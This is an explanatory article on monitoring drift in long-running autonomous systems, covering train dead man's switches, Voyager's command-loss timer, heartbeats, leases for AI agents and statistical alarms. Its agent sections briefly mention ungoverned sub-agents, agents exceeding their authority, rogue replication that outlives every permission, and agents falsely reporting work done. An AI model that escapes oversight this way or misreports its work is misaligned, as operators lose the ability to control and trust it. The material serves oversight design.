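# Detecting drift in long-running autonomous systems: dead man's switches, anomaly alerts and the problem of the expected state

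## What drift is, and how a system that runs unattended is watched

A long-running autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for weeks to years without a person checking each action. The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses one in cancer care: an algorithm estimates patients' chances of dying and prompts doctors to talk with them about treatment and end-of-life wishes. Its predictions got worse during the covid-19 pandemic, but it kept running. A routine technical check eventually revealed the decline, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led a study of the episode, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. Doctors who get no prompt cannot tell that one was due.

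What happened to the algorithm is an example of drift, a lasting departure from the expected state, either in how a system behaves or in the world its builders designed it for. The expected state is the description of correct operation that a monitor compares the system against. For the Pennsylvania algorithm, it might be that most patients who die within the forecast period had high scores beforehand.

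Only a lasting change counts as drift, because many AI systems give varying answers even when nothing has changed. A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, put the same question several times to a tool for finding genetics papers and got different results within a short period. This variation is scatter, and it would be drift if the typical answer had changed between last spring and this autumn.

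Drift can follow several patterns over time. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data for drift research, distinguishes abrupt change, which happens in a single step, from incremental change, which adds a little at every step. In gradual change, the old and new conditions overlap for a while, as when a hospital group moves its clinics to new software one after another. Recurrent change brings back an old condition, as when influenza returns in winter.

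An expected state usually begins as someone's intention, which a monitor cannot measure against. Operators therefore need a reference to stand in for it, such as last year's data, a test set or a written rule, but many have not chosen one. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' views at three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Participants were unsure how to set a baseline and how far a system can stray from it before someone should step in.

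### Four things that can change

The system itself may change when a vendor ships an update, or when it retrains on new data or accumulates memory of past work. An update normally leaves a record, but accumulated memory may leave none that an operator would recognise as a change. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that a system which retains information is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a modification.

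Drift can also occur when the system stays the same but its inputs change. KFF Health News gives the example of a hospital that switches laboratory providers, after which the same blood test might reach the model under another name or in other units. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the study Parikh led, raises the possibility that something similar happened in the Pennsylvania case, because patients suddenly used health care differently in the pandemic and the model had learned from pre-pandemic records. When the cases change but the right answer to each case does not, this is called input drift.

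The right answer for the same case can also change. An expense claim that needed one signature last year may need two this year. This is concept drift in the narrow sense, though some authors use the term for any change in the data. A system that runs long enough will probably encounter both kinds of drift because, as *Drift Happens* (2026) notes, inputs and the meaning of the answers may each evolve over months, years or decades.

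Finally, the measuring instrument can change. Companies now often grade the output of one language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) with a second, called an AI judge. The judge usually runs on another company's servers, and that company can replace it without notice. When a falling average score sets off an alarm, the team cannot tell whether its product got worse or the judge got stricter, a problem described in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026). A steady flow of scores is also little evidence that the judge still works. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced one judge with its successor and found that the new version gave nearly every research proposal the same mark, while still writing a separate, sensible justification for each.

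An observer can easily blame the wrong one of the four. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through the mailbox of one Enron employee, covering the twenty months in which the American energy company approached collapse. Unsafe replies increased over time whether or not the agent had a memory, so corruption by its own memory alone could not explain the rise. The mail itself had grown in volume and become more sensitive.

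### AI agents and what they retain

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. It might search a database, send an email or place an order, then read the result and choose its next step. Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels. The model interprets what it reads and selects actions. The agent is the model together with its memory, its tools and the program that runs it in a loop. The deployed system also includes other agents, human operators and the organisation around them. A test of the model alone can miss faults that arise at the other two levels.

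One feature of agents that matters for drift is the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at a time. Operators usually put their rules at the start of it. As a long task fills the window, the surrounding program has to drop older text or replace it with a summary, a step that engineers call compaction, and a rule can disappear in the process. Anand (2026), in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, imagines an agent that checks company records for several days. By the third day, the rules have fallen out of the window and the agent continues without them. This trade press example is invented, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how often it happens.

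The other feature is stored memory, which the agent keeps outside the context window and searches when a new task seems to need it. It holds past solutions, user preferences and reusable procedures, and according to *DriftGuard* (2026) it has become a standard part of agents in commercial use. Memory makes an agent more useful, but it also means that ordinary work changes the agent's later behaviour, even without an attacker or a software fault. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient and months later uses them in a reply to another patient.

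Summarising also introduces errors. In a second example from the same paper, an agent read in two emails that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It stored this as a range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes much of the gradual drift of memory from the facts to repeated summarising of this kind, since each round loses detail. A user's preferences can also spread to tasks where they have no bearing. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, study cases where a remembered trait, such as thrift or impatience, changes the settings an agent chooses in such tasks.

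An agent can also have a rule for the expected state in its memory and fail to act on it. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop to run with two human employees. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that for months the agent only sent warnings and offered extra training. It recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. The lab had said that it monitored every interaction but also wanted to stay out of the way, so its staff may have noticed the lapse and let it continue.

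### Why ordinary health checks miss this

Software operators already watch their systems closely. A typical health check sends a program a request and confirms that a valid reply arrives promptly. Other tools count errors, measure memory use and trace each request from one component to the next. These methods find breakage, and Rao and colleagues class them as operational monitoring, which concerns whether service stays consistent. They use a separate category, functionality monitoring, for checking whether a system still works as intended.

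A system can make a bad decision and still produce a valid output. When a conventional program goes wrong, it often violates a condition that a programmer wrote down, such as that a field must be filled in or a file must exist. An inaccurate prediction violates no such condition. If a model estimates a patient's risk of death, 10% and 40% are equally valid outputs, and we can tell which was closer to the truth only from what later happens to the patient.

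Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* describes a case from the consultancy's own work. A clinical reviewer asked an agent for hospital readmission rates among heart failure patients in one type of insurance plan. The agent wrote a database query that ran and returned a plausible figure. But the figure covered the wrong mix of insurance plans and started a year too early. It also relied on a stored grouping of diagnosis codes that had become outdated when new codes for heart failure were added. The reviewer caught all three mistakes, which the automated evaluation had missed because it checked only whether the query ran and whether the output seemed plausible.

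More checks of the same kind may not help much. According to a commentary from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, an agent can pass a check at every step and still reach the wrong result, because each acceptable decision becomes the input to the next. The commentary includes no data, but the Thoughtworks case fits it reasonably well, because each of the three errors looked plausible on its own.

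### Three kinds of monitor

Having people review everything a system does is seldom practical when it runs all day. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that even recording everything can cost too much, using the example of a bank that logs every step its agents take. Operators instead rely on devices that alert them when something may need attention.

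The simplest monitors act when an expected signal stops arriving. In a dead man's switch, that signal originally came from a human operator. For example, a train brakes when its driver lets go of a pedal. Unattended machines use a watchdog timer, which restarts or stops the machine unless the machine keeps resetting it, or a heartbeat, a regular message showing that the system is still running. These devices only check whether a system is running, so the Pennsylvania algorithm could have sent a heartbeat on time throughout its decline.

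A statistical alarm compares a measurement with a reference and goes off when the gap is larger than chance would readily explain. The measurement might be a model's error rate, the average age of the patients it sees or the number of emails an agent sends in a day. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual response to such alerts, which is to investigate, repair the data supply or retrain the model. The alarm detects a change but does not identify its cause. If a household's water use doubles, for example, this may be due to a burst pipe or a week with guests. A system that was wrong from its first day may never set off the alarm, because its errors are part of the reference.

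Operators can check whether a system is still right by testing it repeatedly against a fixed standard, as someone might check a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight. The equivalent for AI is an anchor set, a fixed collection of test items with frozen human answers, which the operator has the AI re-score at intervals. Li uses one to check the judge. Because the items never change, a change in the judge's scores on them means that the judge has changed. *How to handle an AI agent that outgrows its mandate*, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, proposes holding back some of an agent's original tasks and repeatedly grading its work on them, with the agent's mandate stored outside its own memory. However, a fixed test covers only the cases in it, and its frozen answers can go out of date, so a system that has correctly adapted to concept drift would fail.

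### False alarms, delays and late answers

A false alarm is an alert when nothing relevant has changed, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast. Detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the alarm. For a given detector, fewer false alarms mean a longer delay. A less sensitive smoke detector ignores the toast but takes longer to react to a real fire. False alarms also take up people's time, because somebody has to look into each one to find out that it was false.

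Checking whether a system is still right often requires an outcome label, the correct answer that people learn later and use to score a prediction or decision. A rain forecast gets its label the next day, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration computes weekly for more than five million veterans. The score estimates the chance of a hospital stay or death within 90 days, so the full set of labels for today's scores is three months away. Counting the high-risk patients wouldn't reveal a decline sooner, because the agency converts the estimates into percentile ranks, and the top tenth of a ranking holds about a tenth of the veterans however poor the predictions become.

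Hospitals sometimes use a quicker substitute. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) mentions billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days. A substitute shortens the wait but can itself drift, for instance when a hospital changes how it bills. For much of what AI agents do, no label ever arrives, because nobody records what the best email or the best stock order would have been. The operator then has to rely on a human reader's opinion or an AI judge's score, and both can also shift over months.

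## What the absence of a signal can show: dead man's switches, watchdog timers and heartbeats

Dead man's switches, watchdog timers and heartbeats use few resources and work quickly because they need neither an outcome label nor a judge. However, they can only detect faults that interrupt a signal.

### The handle and the pedal

The oldest of these devices is the spring-loaded handle of an electric train. The driver must hold the handle pushed or twisted against the spring for as long as the train moves. If the driver faints and lets go, the spring returns the handle, which cuts the power and applies the emergency brake without anyone else having to notice. Steam locomotives had less need of this because a fireman rode beside the driver and could usually stop the train, whereas the driver of an underground train often sits alone.

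Some trains have a pedal instead. In both designs the equipment measures the force on a spring, and engineers infer from it that a conscious person is at the controls. That inference failed near Sydney in 2003.

On the morning of 31 January, a passenger train bound for Port Kembla left Waterfall station and accelerated at full power along a mostly downhill stretch. It entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. According to *Waterfall*, the New South Wales Ministry of Transport's final report on the state's investigation, a medical condition had very probably incapacitated the driver soon after the train left the station.

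The train had a dead man's system, and its parts passed their tests after the crash. A driver could satisfy it with either a twist handle or a foot pedal. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, and either letting go or pressing too hard would set off the brakes. But a limp leg can weigh about the right amount to hold it there. When investigators measured the pedals on this train and five others, it took 84 to 96 newtons to set them, roughly the weight of nine kilograms. After that, a pedal stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

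The investigators then asked three police volunteers with the driver's build to act as an incapacitated driver in a simulator, and repeated some of the trials on a moving train. A driver heavier than 110 kg could unintentionally hold the pedal in position with the weight of both legs. The driver of the crashed train weighed about 118 kg.

The operator, the State Rail Authority, had known about the weakness for more than 14 years. In 1988, the year these trains entered service, an instructor reported that the weight of a driver's resting legs was enough to hold the pedal. The manufacturer said in 1990 that it could not reproduce the effect, but conceded in 1991 that it was possible in theory for a driver above 115 kg. Letters and risk assessments continued for another decade, but nobody fixed the pedal. The routine tests could not have revealed the problem, because they checked that the pedal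 could detect a foot, not whether it could detect that a driver was unconscious. Drivers checked the basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on.

Some drivers also seem to have defeated the pedal on purpose. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from using the system, which gave them a reason to bypass it. Investigators checked 29 randomly chosen cars and found wear marks under every desk that matched a wooden flagstick wedged against the pedal. In eight cars somebody had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. There was no evidence that the driver of the crashed train had ever wedged the pedal.

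### Requiring a fresh response

A train's vigilance device requires repeated responses from the driver, because a stick or a limp leg can supply constant pressure but cannot release a button and press it again on cue. After a set time without a response, the device shows a light, then sounds a buzzer, and finally applies the brakes. A response at any point restarts the cycle. In newer versions, ordinary driving actions such as moving the throttle count as a response, and the cycle depends on the train's speed.

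The Waterfall train had no vigilance device. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last likely action, applying full power, and the train reaching the curve. An expert report for the inquiry concluded that the vigilance device on the operator's modified intercity trains would have braked in time. The NSW Ministry of Transport still warned against relying on it completely, because on another stretch of track a train could reach a dangerous speed in less than the device's shortest cycle. A shorter cycle would detect a driver's collapse sooner, but it would also prompt healthy drivers more often, and they may learn to press the button by reflex.

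The railway's other safeguard was the guard, who rode at the opposite end of the train and had not been trained to recognise when it was speeding. The guard also inferred that something was wrong from a missing signal, but too late, when the train failed to brake at the usual place.

### Watchdog timers and the Voyager probes

A watchdog timer monitors a program instead of a driver. A counter on a separate circuit runs down from, say, two seconds, and the program has to reset it by writing to it before it reaches zero. If the program gets stuck, no write arrives, the counter reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer. The circuit has to be separate because a stuck program cannot be relied on to restart itself.

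Programmers can defeat a watchdog much as the drivers defeated the pedal. The easy way to keep the counter from running out is to reset it from a small routine that the computer's clock triggers every second, but that routine may keep running while the main program hangs. Some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault, since a runaway program can send resets in a tight loop.

Spacecraft carry a slower version, the command-loss timer. Ludwig and Taylor's *Voyager Telecommunications* describes the one on the two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977. Any valid command from Earth restarts the timer, and about once a week the ground team sends a command just to restart it. If the timer runs out, the onboard software acts as though the probe's receiving equipment had failed and switches to spare parts, one after another, until a command gets through.

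This saved Voyager 2. On 6 April 1978, its fault-protection software switched from the main receiver to the backup, where a capacitor had already failed. Engineers commanded the probe back to the main receiver, but that soon failed too, leaving Voyager 2 unable to hear Earth. After seven days without a signal, the software switched to the damaged backup again, and the team has used it ever since, including for the visits to Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. A healthy Voyager receiver can follow a signal across about 100,000 hertz, but this one manages only about 100, and a temperature change of a quarter of a degree shifts its frequency by that much. Engineers therefore search for the right frequency about twice a week.

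An expired timer does not prove that the receiver is broken. Ludwig and Taylor note that the timer will also run out if a mistake or a station fault on Earth keeps the weekly command from going out. Matsumoto (2016), in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*, reports that the team set the limit to six weeks and sends the weekly reset when an antenna is free. The probe can therefore miss five resets in a row without consequence, but a real receiver fault could last six weeks before the software responds. That delay is tolerable for a probe with a year's routine work stored on board.

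### Who sends the signal and who waits

| Device | Sender | Receiver | Typical wait | Response to silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-loaded handle or pedal | Driver | Train | None | Emergency brake |
| Vigilance device | Driver | Train | About a minute | Warnings, then brakes |
| Watchdog timer | Program | Separate circuit | Often seconds | Restart |
| Voyager command-loss timer | Ground station | Spacecraft | Six weeks | Switch to spare equipment |
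| Heartbeat | Machine | Operator or monitoring program | Seconds to a day | Alert |

A dead man's switch relies on a signal from the operator to the machine. If the operator is gone and the signal stops, the machine can respond on its own. A heartbeat is a signal from the machine to the people monitoring it. Its absence can alert them that the machine has failed, but this helps only if someone is there to act. A system that runs for months may need both. A company with an autonomous purchasing agent would want to know if the agent stopped, and would also want the agent to stop if everyone responsible for it had left.

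Heartbeats catch some faults that error messages miss, because a dead machine cannot send an error message. A crash, a power cut and a severed cable all stop the heartbeat and so trigger the same alert. But the program that listens for heartbeats can also fail, as the alarm software in an Ohio control room did before the North American blackout of 2003, so it needs to send its own heartbeat to a separate machine.

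A kill switch, such as the emergency stop that European law requires on most machinery, has the opposite default. The machine keeps running until somebody notices a problem and presses the button. The hospital staff in Pennsylvania could presumably have turned off their mortality algorithm on any day of its decline if they had known about it. A software circuit breaker falls somewhere in between. It halts the system automatically when a measurement, such as the number of actions an agent takes in an hour, crosses a limit. Nobody has to press anything, but the fault has to show up in that measurement.

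### How long to wait

Every device that waits for a periodic signal needs a timeout, the length of silence after which it acts. Suppose a server sends a heartbeat each minute and 61 seconds have passed since the last one. The server may have crashed, or the message may be delayed in the network. If there is no upper limit on how long a message can take, the receiver cannot tell which from silence alone, however long it waits.

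In October 2024, for example, Voyager 1's transmissions appeared to stop, but the probe was transmitting on a frequency that nobody was listening to. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter* describes how engineers came to suspect that the probe's fault protection had turned off the main transmitter and switched to a much fainter one, which it had last used in 1981. They sent a command on 22 October to check, and regained contact two days later.

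In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered a group of computers that must agree on a value, such as whether a payment went through. They proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, no deterministic procedure guarantees that the group will ever agree. Roughly speaking, the others cannot safely wait for a silent computer, because it may have crashed, or go on without it, because it may still send a message that changes the result.

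Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, asked how good a detector has to be if it may sometimes be wrong. They separated two properties:

- **Completeness** means that every crashed process eventually comes under permanent suspicion. In the strong form, every working process suspects it.
- **Accuracy** limits false suspicion. In the strong form, no process comes under suspicion before it has crashed.

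A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by never suspecting any. Chandra and Toueg proved that a much weaker form of accuracy is enough for processes to reach agreement, provided the detector is complete and most of the processes keep working. This form requires only that, after some point that nobody needs to know in advance, there is at least one working process that no working process suspects any more.

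A detector can lengthen its timeout after every false suspicion. If the delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the timeout will eventually exceed it and the false suspicions will end. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, so it is of little help when a failure must be detected within a fixed time, as on a train approaching a curve.

A fixed timeout also gives only a yes or a no. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed a suspicion level that rises as the silence continues:

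suspicion = −log₁₀(probability that a heartbeat arrives later than now)

The detector estimates this probability from the gaps between recent heartbeats. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds, about 16% of them will be longer than 65 seconds. Suspicion is therefore 0.8 after 65 seconds of silence, 1.6 after 70, 2.9 after 75 and 4.5 after 80.

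If an operator sets the alarm threshold at 3, the alarm sounds after about 75 seconds without a heartbeat. One healthy gap in a thousand lasts that long, so a system that sends 1,440 heartbeats a day will raise one or two false alarms daily. Raising the threshold to 5 lengthens the wait to 81 seconds and cuts false alarms to about one in 70 days. These figures assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution. Real networks occasionally stall for far longer than that distribution predicts, so false alarms are likely to be more frequent.

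Another weakness matters more for drift. The detector learns from recent gaps, so its estimate of a normal gap changes with the system. If the gap between a server's heartbeats grows by a second a week, the average rises too, and the suspicion level stays low even after the server has become several times slower than its owner intended.

### Leases for agents that nobody owns

A system can sometimes proceed without finding out whether a silent machine is dead. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed permissions, called leases, that expire unless the holder renews them. These were meant for computers that keep local copies of shared files. For example, a server promises one of these computers that it will not change a file for ten seconds without that computer's approval. If the computer goes silent, the server waits until the ten seconds are over before changing the file. By then,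 the computer's permission to use its old copy has expired, whether it crashed or was only slow. The two clocks must run at nearly the same speed, or the computer might keep using its copy after the lease has ended.

AI agents create a similar problem of leftover permissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists a failure in which somebody terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it started keep running, unseen and ungoverned. The same could happen when an employee starts an agent and then leaves the company. A kill switch doesn't help in these cases because nobody knows the agents are still running.

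With a lease, the agent's access to email, databases and payments would expire after, say, 24 hours, and no sub-agent's lease could outlast its supervisor's. If a supervisor stops at noon on Tuesday, all its sub-agents lose their access by noon on Wednesday, including any that people have forgotten about.

A lease that the agent renews itself, or that a script renews by approving every request, is like a pedal held down by a wedged flagstick. A renewal means more if it comes from a named person who has looked at the agent's recent work. The services that the agent uses should enforce the expiry themselves, because an instruction in the agent's context window can disappear when the window fills up. They should also check the lease each time the agent acts. Reid and colleagues describe agents that make binding commitments beyond their current authority, often because the authority was verified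 only at the start of the job.

A lease's time limit binds an agent only if the agent depends on whoever issued the lease. Reid and colleagues also list rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself and secures its own computing power. Such an agent could keep running after every permission from its former owner had expired. The argument for leases in this setting is also a design argument, based on how they work in other software, so we can't infer from it how many ownerless agents they would stop in practice.

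### Why a steady heartbeat proves so little

A system can have a valid lease and a perfect heartbeat while it does its job badly or not at all. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes such faults in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. In a gray failure, a fault affects a component's users but its failure detector does not detect it. For example, a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others) could lose its network connection while its heartbeats still arrived, because they travelled by a local route through the host computer. Repairs began only after the customer complained.

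The gap between running and working can be wider with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. The agent found suppliers, adjusted its stock and answered customers, so it would have passed any check for activity. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money overall. An improved version later did much better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. To see the problem, someone had to compare the accounts with the goal of making a profit.

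Operators can make a heartbeat more informative by changing what triggers it. Suppose an agent enters invoices into a ledger. If a separate routine reports every minute that the agent is running, the reports will continue while the agent reads the same invoice over and over. If the system instead sends a heartbeat only after the agent enters an invoice and a check confirms that the ledger still balances, a missing heartbeat would also reveal a stuck agent, a lost database connection or a failed check. Having the ledger software send the heartbeat is better still, because an agent can report work it has not done.

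The work-based heartbeat needs a longer timeout than a signal that follows a clock, because invoices take varying amounts of time to process. It may also set off a false alarm on a Sunday if there are no invoices. The operator can avoid this by sending a test invoice with a known answer every hour. If that is too much effort, a daily count of completed runs is a modest improvement on a timed heartbeat, because the count falls to zero when other software stops calling an algorithm.

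A heartbeat can show only what the check behind it tests. In the Thoughtworks case, the database query ran and returned a plausible figure for the wrong patients, so a heartbeat tied to that evaluation would have arrived on time. Matsumoto describes a stricter check for Voyager, a program that compares data from one of the probe's computers with a simulator's predictions and alerts the operators to any deviation. This works because the probe follows a stored schedule that repeats every year. An agent that answers whatever email comes in has no such schedule, so a simulator could predict much less of its behavior.

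### What should happen when the signal stops

Engineers call a response fail-safe if it leaves the system in a harmless state. For a lawnmower, that means stopping, and American rules require the blades of a walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the control. Stopping is usually right for a train too. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so some small planes now have equipment that flies them to the nearest airport and lands them if the pilot no longer responds.

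After a serious error in a Voyager probe's command computer, the software typically halts its current activities and waits for instructions from Earth. Waiting would achieve nothing if the probe could no longer receive commands. In that case, Ludwig and Taylor explain, the probe starts a backup mission after four unsuccessful rounds of switching equipment. It keeps its antenna pointed at Earth, makes its measurements and sends back data until it stops working. Neither probe had needed the backup mission by 2016, according to Matsumoto. The team lost its hardware test bed early in the interstellar mission, so it has to test changes to the command computer's software in simulation.

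A watchdog usually responds to a fault with a restart, which works well if the fault lies in the program's temporary state but does nothing about a cause that remains. Huang and colleagues describe an Azure storage server that was short of space while a reporting bug hid the shortage. The storage manager kept sending it data, and the server crashed, restarted and crashed again. Eventually the system took it out of service. This put more load on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way. A simple precaution is to count the restarts and call a person after the third or fourth.

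Operators can also hand the work to a standby. If the first agent was only slow, both agents may then pay the same invoice. Leases help here as well, because the standby can wait until the first agent's permission to make payments has expired.

For an AI agent, an abrupt stop may leave a task half done, such as a refund that has left one account but not reached the other. It may be better for the agent to accept no new tasks, finish or reverse the current one, and then keep only read access. The lease can also run out through an oversight. If the owner of a payroll agent goes on holiday and nobody renews the lease, the staff don't get paid. A warning some days before expiry and a second person authorised to renew would prevent most such cases.

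Whatever the response, operators need to trigger it deliberately from time to time. When Voyager 2's software switched to the backup receiver in April 1978, the team discovered only then that a capacitor in the receiver had already failed.

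## How statistical alarms detect a departure from a fixed reference

Unlike a heartbeat, which either arrives or does not, most measurements of a system vary even when it is working normally, so operators need a rule for telling drift from ordinary variation. Statisticians have developed such rules since the 1920s, at first for factories. The rules are simplest when the expected state is known and constant, so we start with that case.

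### Control charts

Engineers use Walter Shewhart's control chart in two stages. In the first, they collect measurements from a period when the process worked well, check them for signs of trouble, and calculate the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values scatter. They then draw limits on the chart, usually three standard deviations above and below the mean. In the second stage, they plot each new measurement and investigate any that falls outside the limits. The limits stay fixed during this stage so that they cannot drift along with the process.

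Suppose an agent takes 50 seconds on average to enter an invoice, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The limits are then 35 and 65 seconds. If the times follow a normal distribution, about one invoice in 370 will fall outside them by chance. The chart's average run length, the mean number of observations until an alarm, is therefore about 370 when the process has not changed. Individual runs vary a lot, and nearly a quarter of such charts would raise a false alarm within the first 100 invoices.

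If the agent slows to an average of 55 seconds, a shift of one standard deviation, the chart takes 44 invoices on average to detect it. Most of the slower times are still under the 65-second limit, and the basic chart checks each time separately. Engineers can add rules, such as an alarm after seven successive values above the mean, which detect small shifts sooner but also cause more false alarms.

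### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations instead. To detect an increase, the operator calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Here x(t) is the latest measurement, and the sum starts at zero. Because of the allowance k, the sum tends to fall while the process is unchanged and to rise once the mean has increased by more than k. It cannot go below zero, so a long good period does not build up a credit that a later fault would have to use up first. A second sum with the signs reversed detects decreases.

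The series below comes from *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of a quality control textbook. It consists of random numbers with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean that rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth observation. We can treat each number as the agent's time on one invoice, in seconds. With k set to half a standard deviation (2.5 seconds) and h to five standard deviations (25 seconds), each invoice adds its excess over 52.5 seconds to the sum.

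| Invoice | Seconds | Excess over 52.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −12.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 51.2 | −1.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −7.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −2.7 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 6.8 | 21.7 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 3.2 | 24.9 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 4.7 | 29.6 |

The alarm comes at the twelfth invoice, the fifth since the slowdown began. No invoice takes more than 65 seconds, so a Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm. The sum also gives a rough estimate of the new mean, 52.5 + 29.6/11 = 55.2 seconds, where 11 is the number of invoices since the sum was last at zero. The estimate is a little low because six of those invoices came before the shift.

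The textbook also gives average run lengths for normal data. Its figures for the cumulative sum apply to the upward and downward sums used together. Either sum alone would go about twice as long between false alarms.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart, three-sigma limits | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
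| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a very large shift, so engineers often run both, although they then get the false alarms of both. Another common chart plots a weighted average in which older values count for less. With suitable settings, its run lengths are almost the same as those of the cumulative sum.

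### The shortest possible delay

Lowering h shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how good the best possible compromise is. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain, Lorden required a minimum average run length between false alarms and looked for the rule with the smallest expected delay in the worst case. When the required run length is large, that delay is approximately

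ln(average run length between false alarms) / information per observation

The information measures how much evidence one observation provides about whether the change has happened. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable an observation is after the change than before it, averaged over the observations that follow the change. The unit is the nat.

Lorden showed that Page's sum approaches this limit as the required run length grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the sum is exactly optimal at every run length. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

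Suppose we start a new test at every observation, each with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Lorden proved that if we raise the alarm as soon as any of these tests does, false alarms will be at least 100 observations apart on average. Each test raises its alarm once the data are 100 times more probable under the change than without it. The probability ratios from successive observations multiply, so the number of observations needed to reach this threshold grows with the threshold's logarithm.

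Suppose each observation carries 0.05 nats of evidence, roughly what one completed task provides when an agent's error rate rises from 5% to 13%. At a false-alarm level of 1%, the expected delay is ln(100)/0.05, or about 92 tasks. If people check five tasks a day, that is more than two weeks. Lowering the level to 0.01% makes false alarms a hundred times rarer but only doubles the delay, to 184 tasks.

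Small changes take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises only from 5% to 10%, each task provides 0.021 nats of evidence and the delay at the 1% level is 223 tasks. No algorithm can shorten this delay by much, so an operator who needs a faster alarm has to check more tasks or find a measurement that the fault affects more strongly.

The formula leaves out terms that matter when delays are short. For a shift of one standard deviation, which carries 0.5 nats per observation, it gives a delay of about 14 observations for a one-sided sum with the settings in the table. The true average is about 10.

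### Why a repeated significance test fails

Many teams would instead repeat an ordinary significance test. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that compares its chatbot's traffic from one week to the next. The measured difference of 0.018 nats exceeds the 0.0073 needed for significance at the 5% level. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.015 nats, the team would need about 2,400 prompts a week.

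A 5% significance level is reasonable for one comparison. But a weekly test at that level gives a false alarm in 5% of the weeks when nothing has changed, or 2.6 times a year on average. A daily test would give about 18 a year. If the daily results are independent, a false alarm within two weeks is more likely than not.

Pooling all the data since launch and testing the total each day still produces false alarms. The total has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck on any particular day, but it fluctuates, and if the testing never stops, it will eventually cross. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) makes the general point that fixed-sample tests lose their guarantees when people can look at the data and stop whenever they like.

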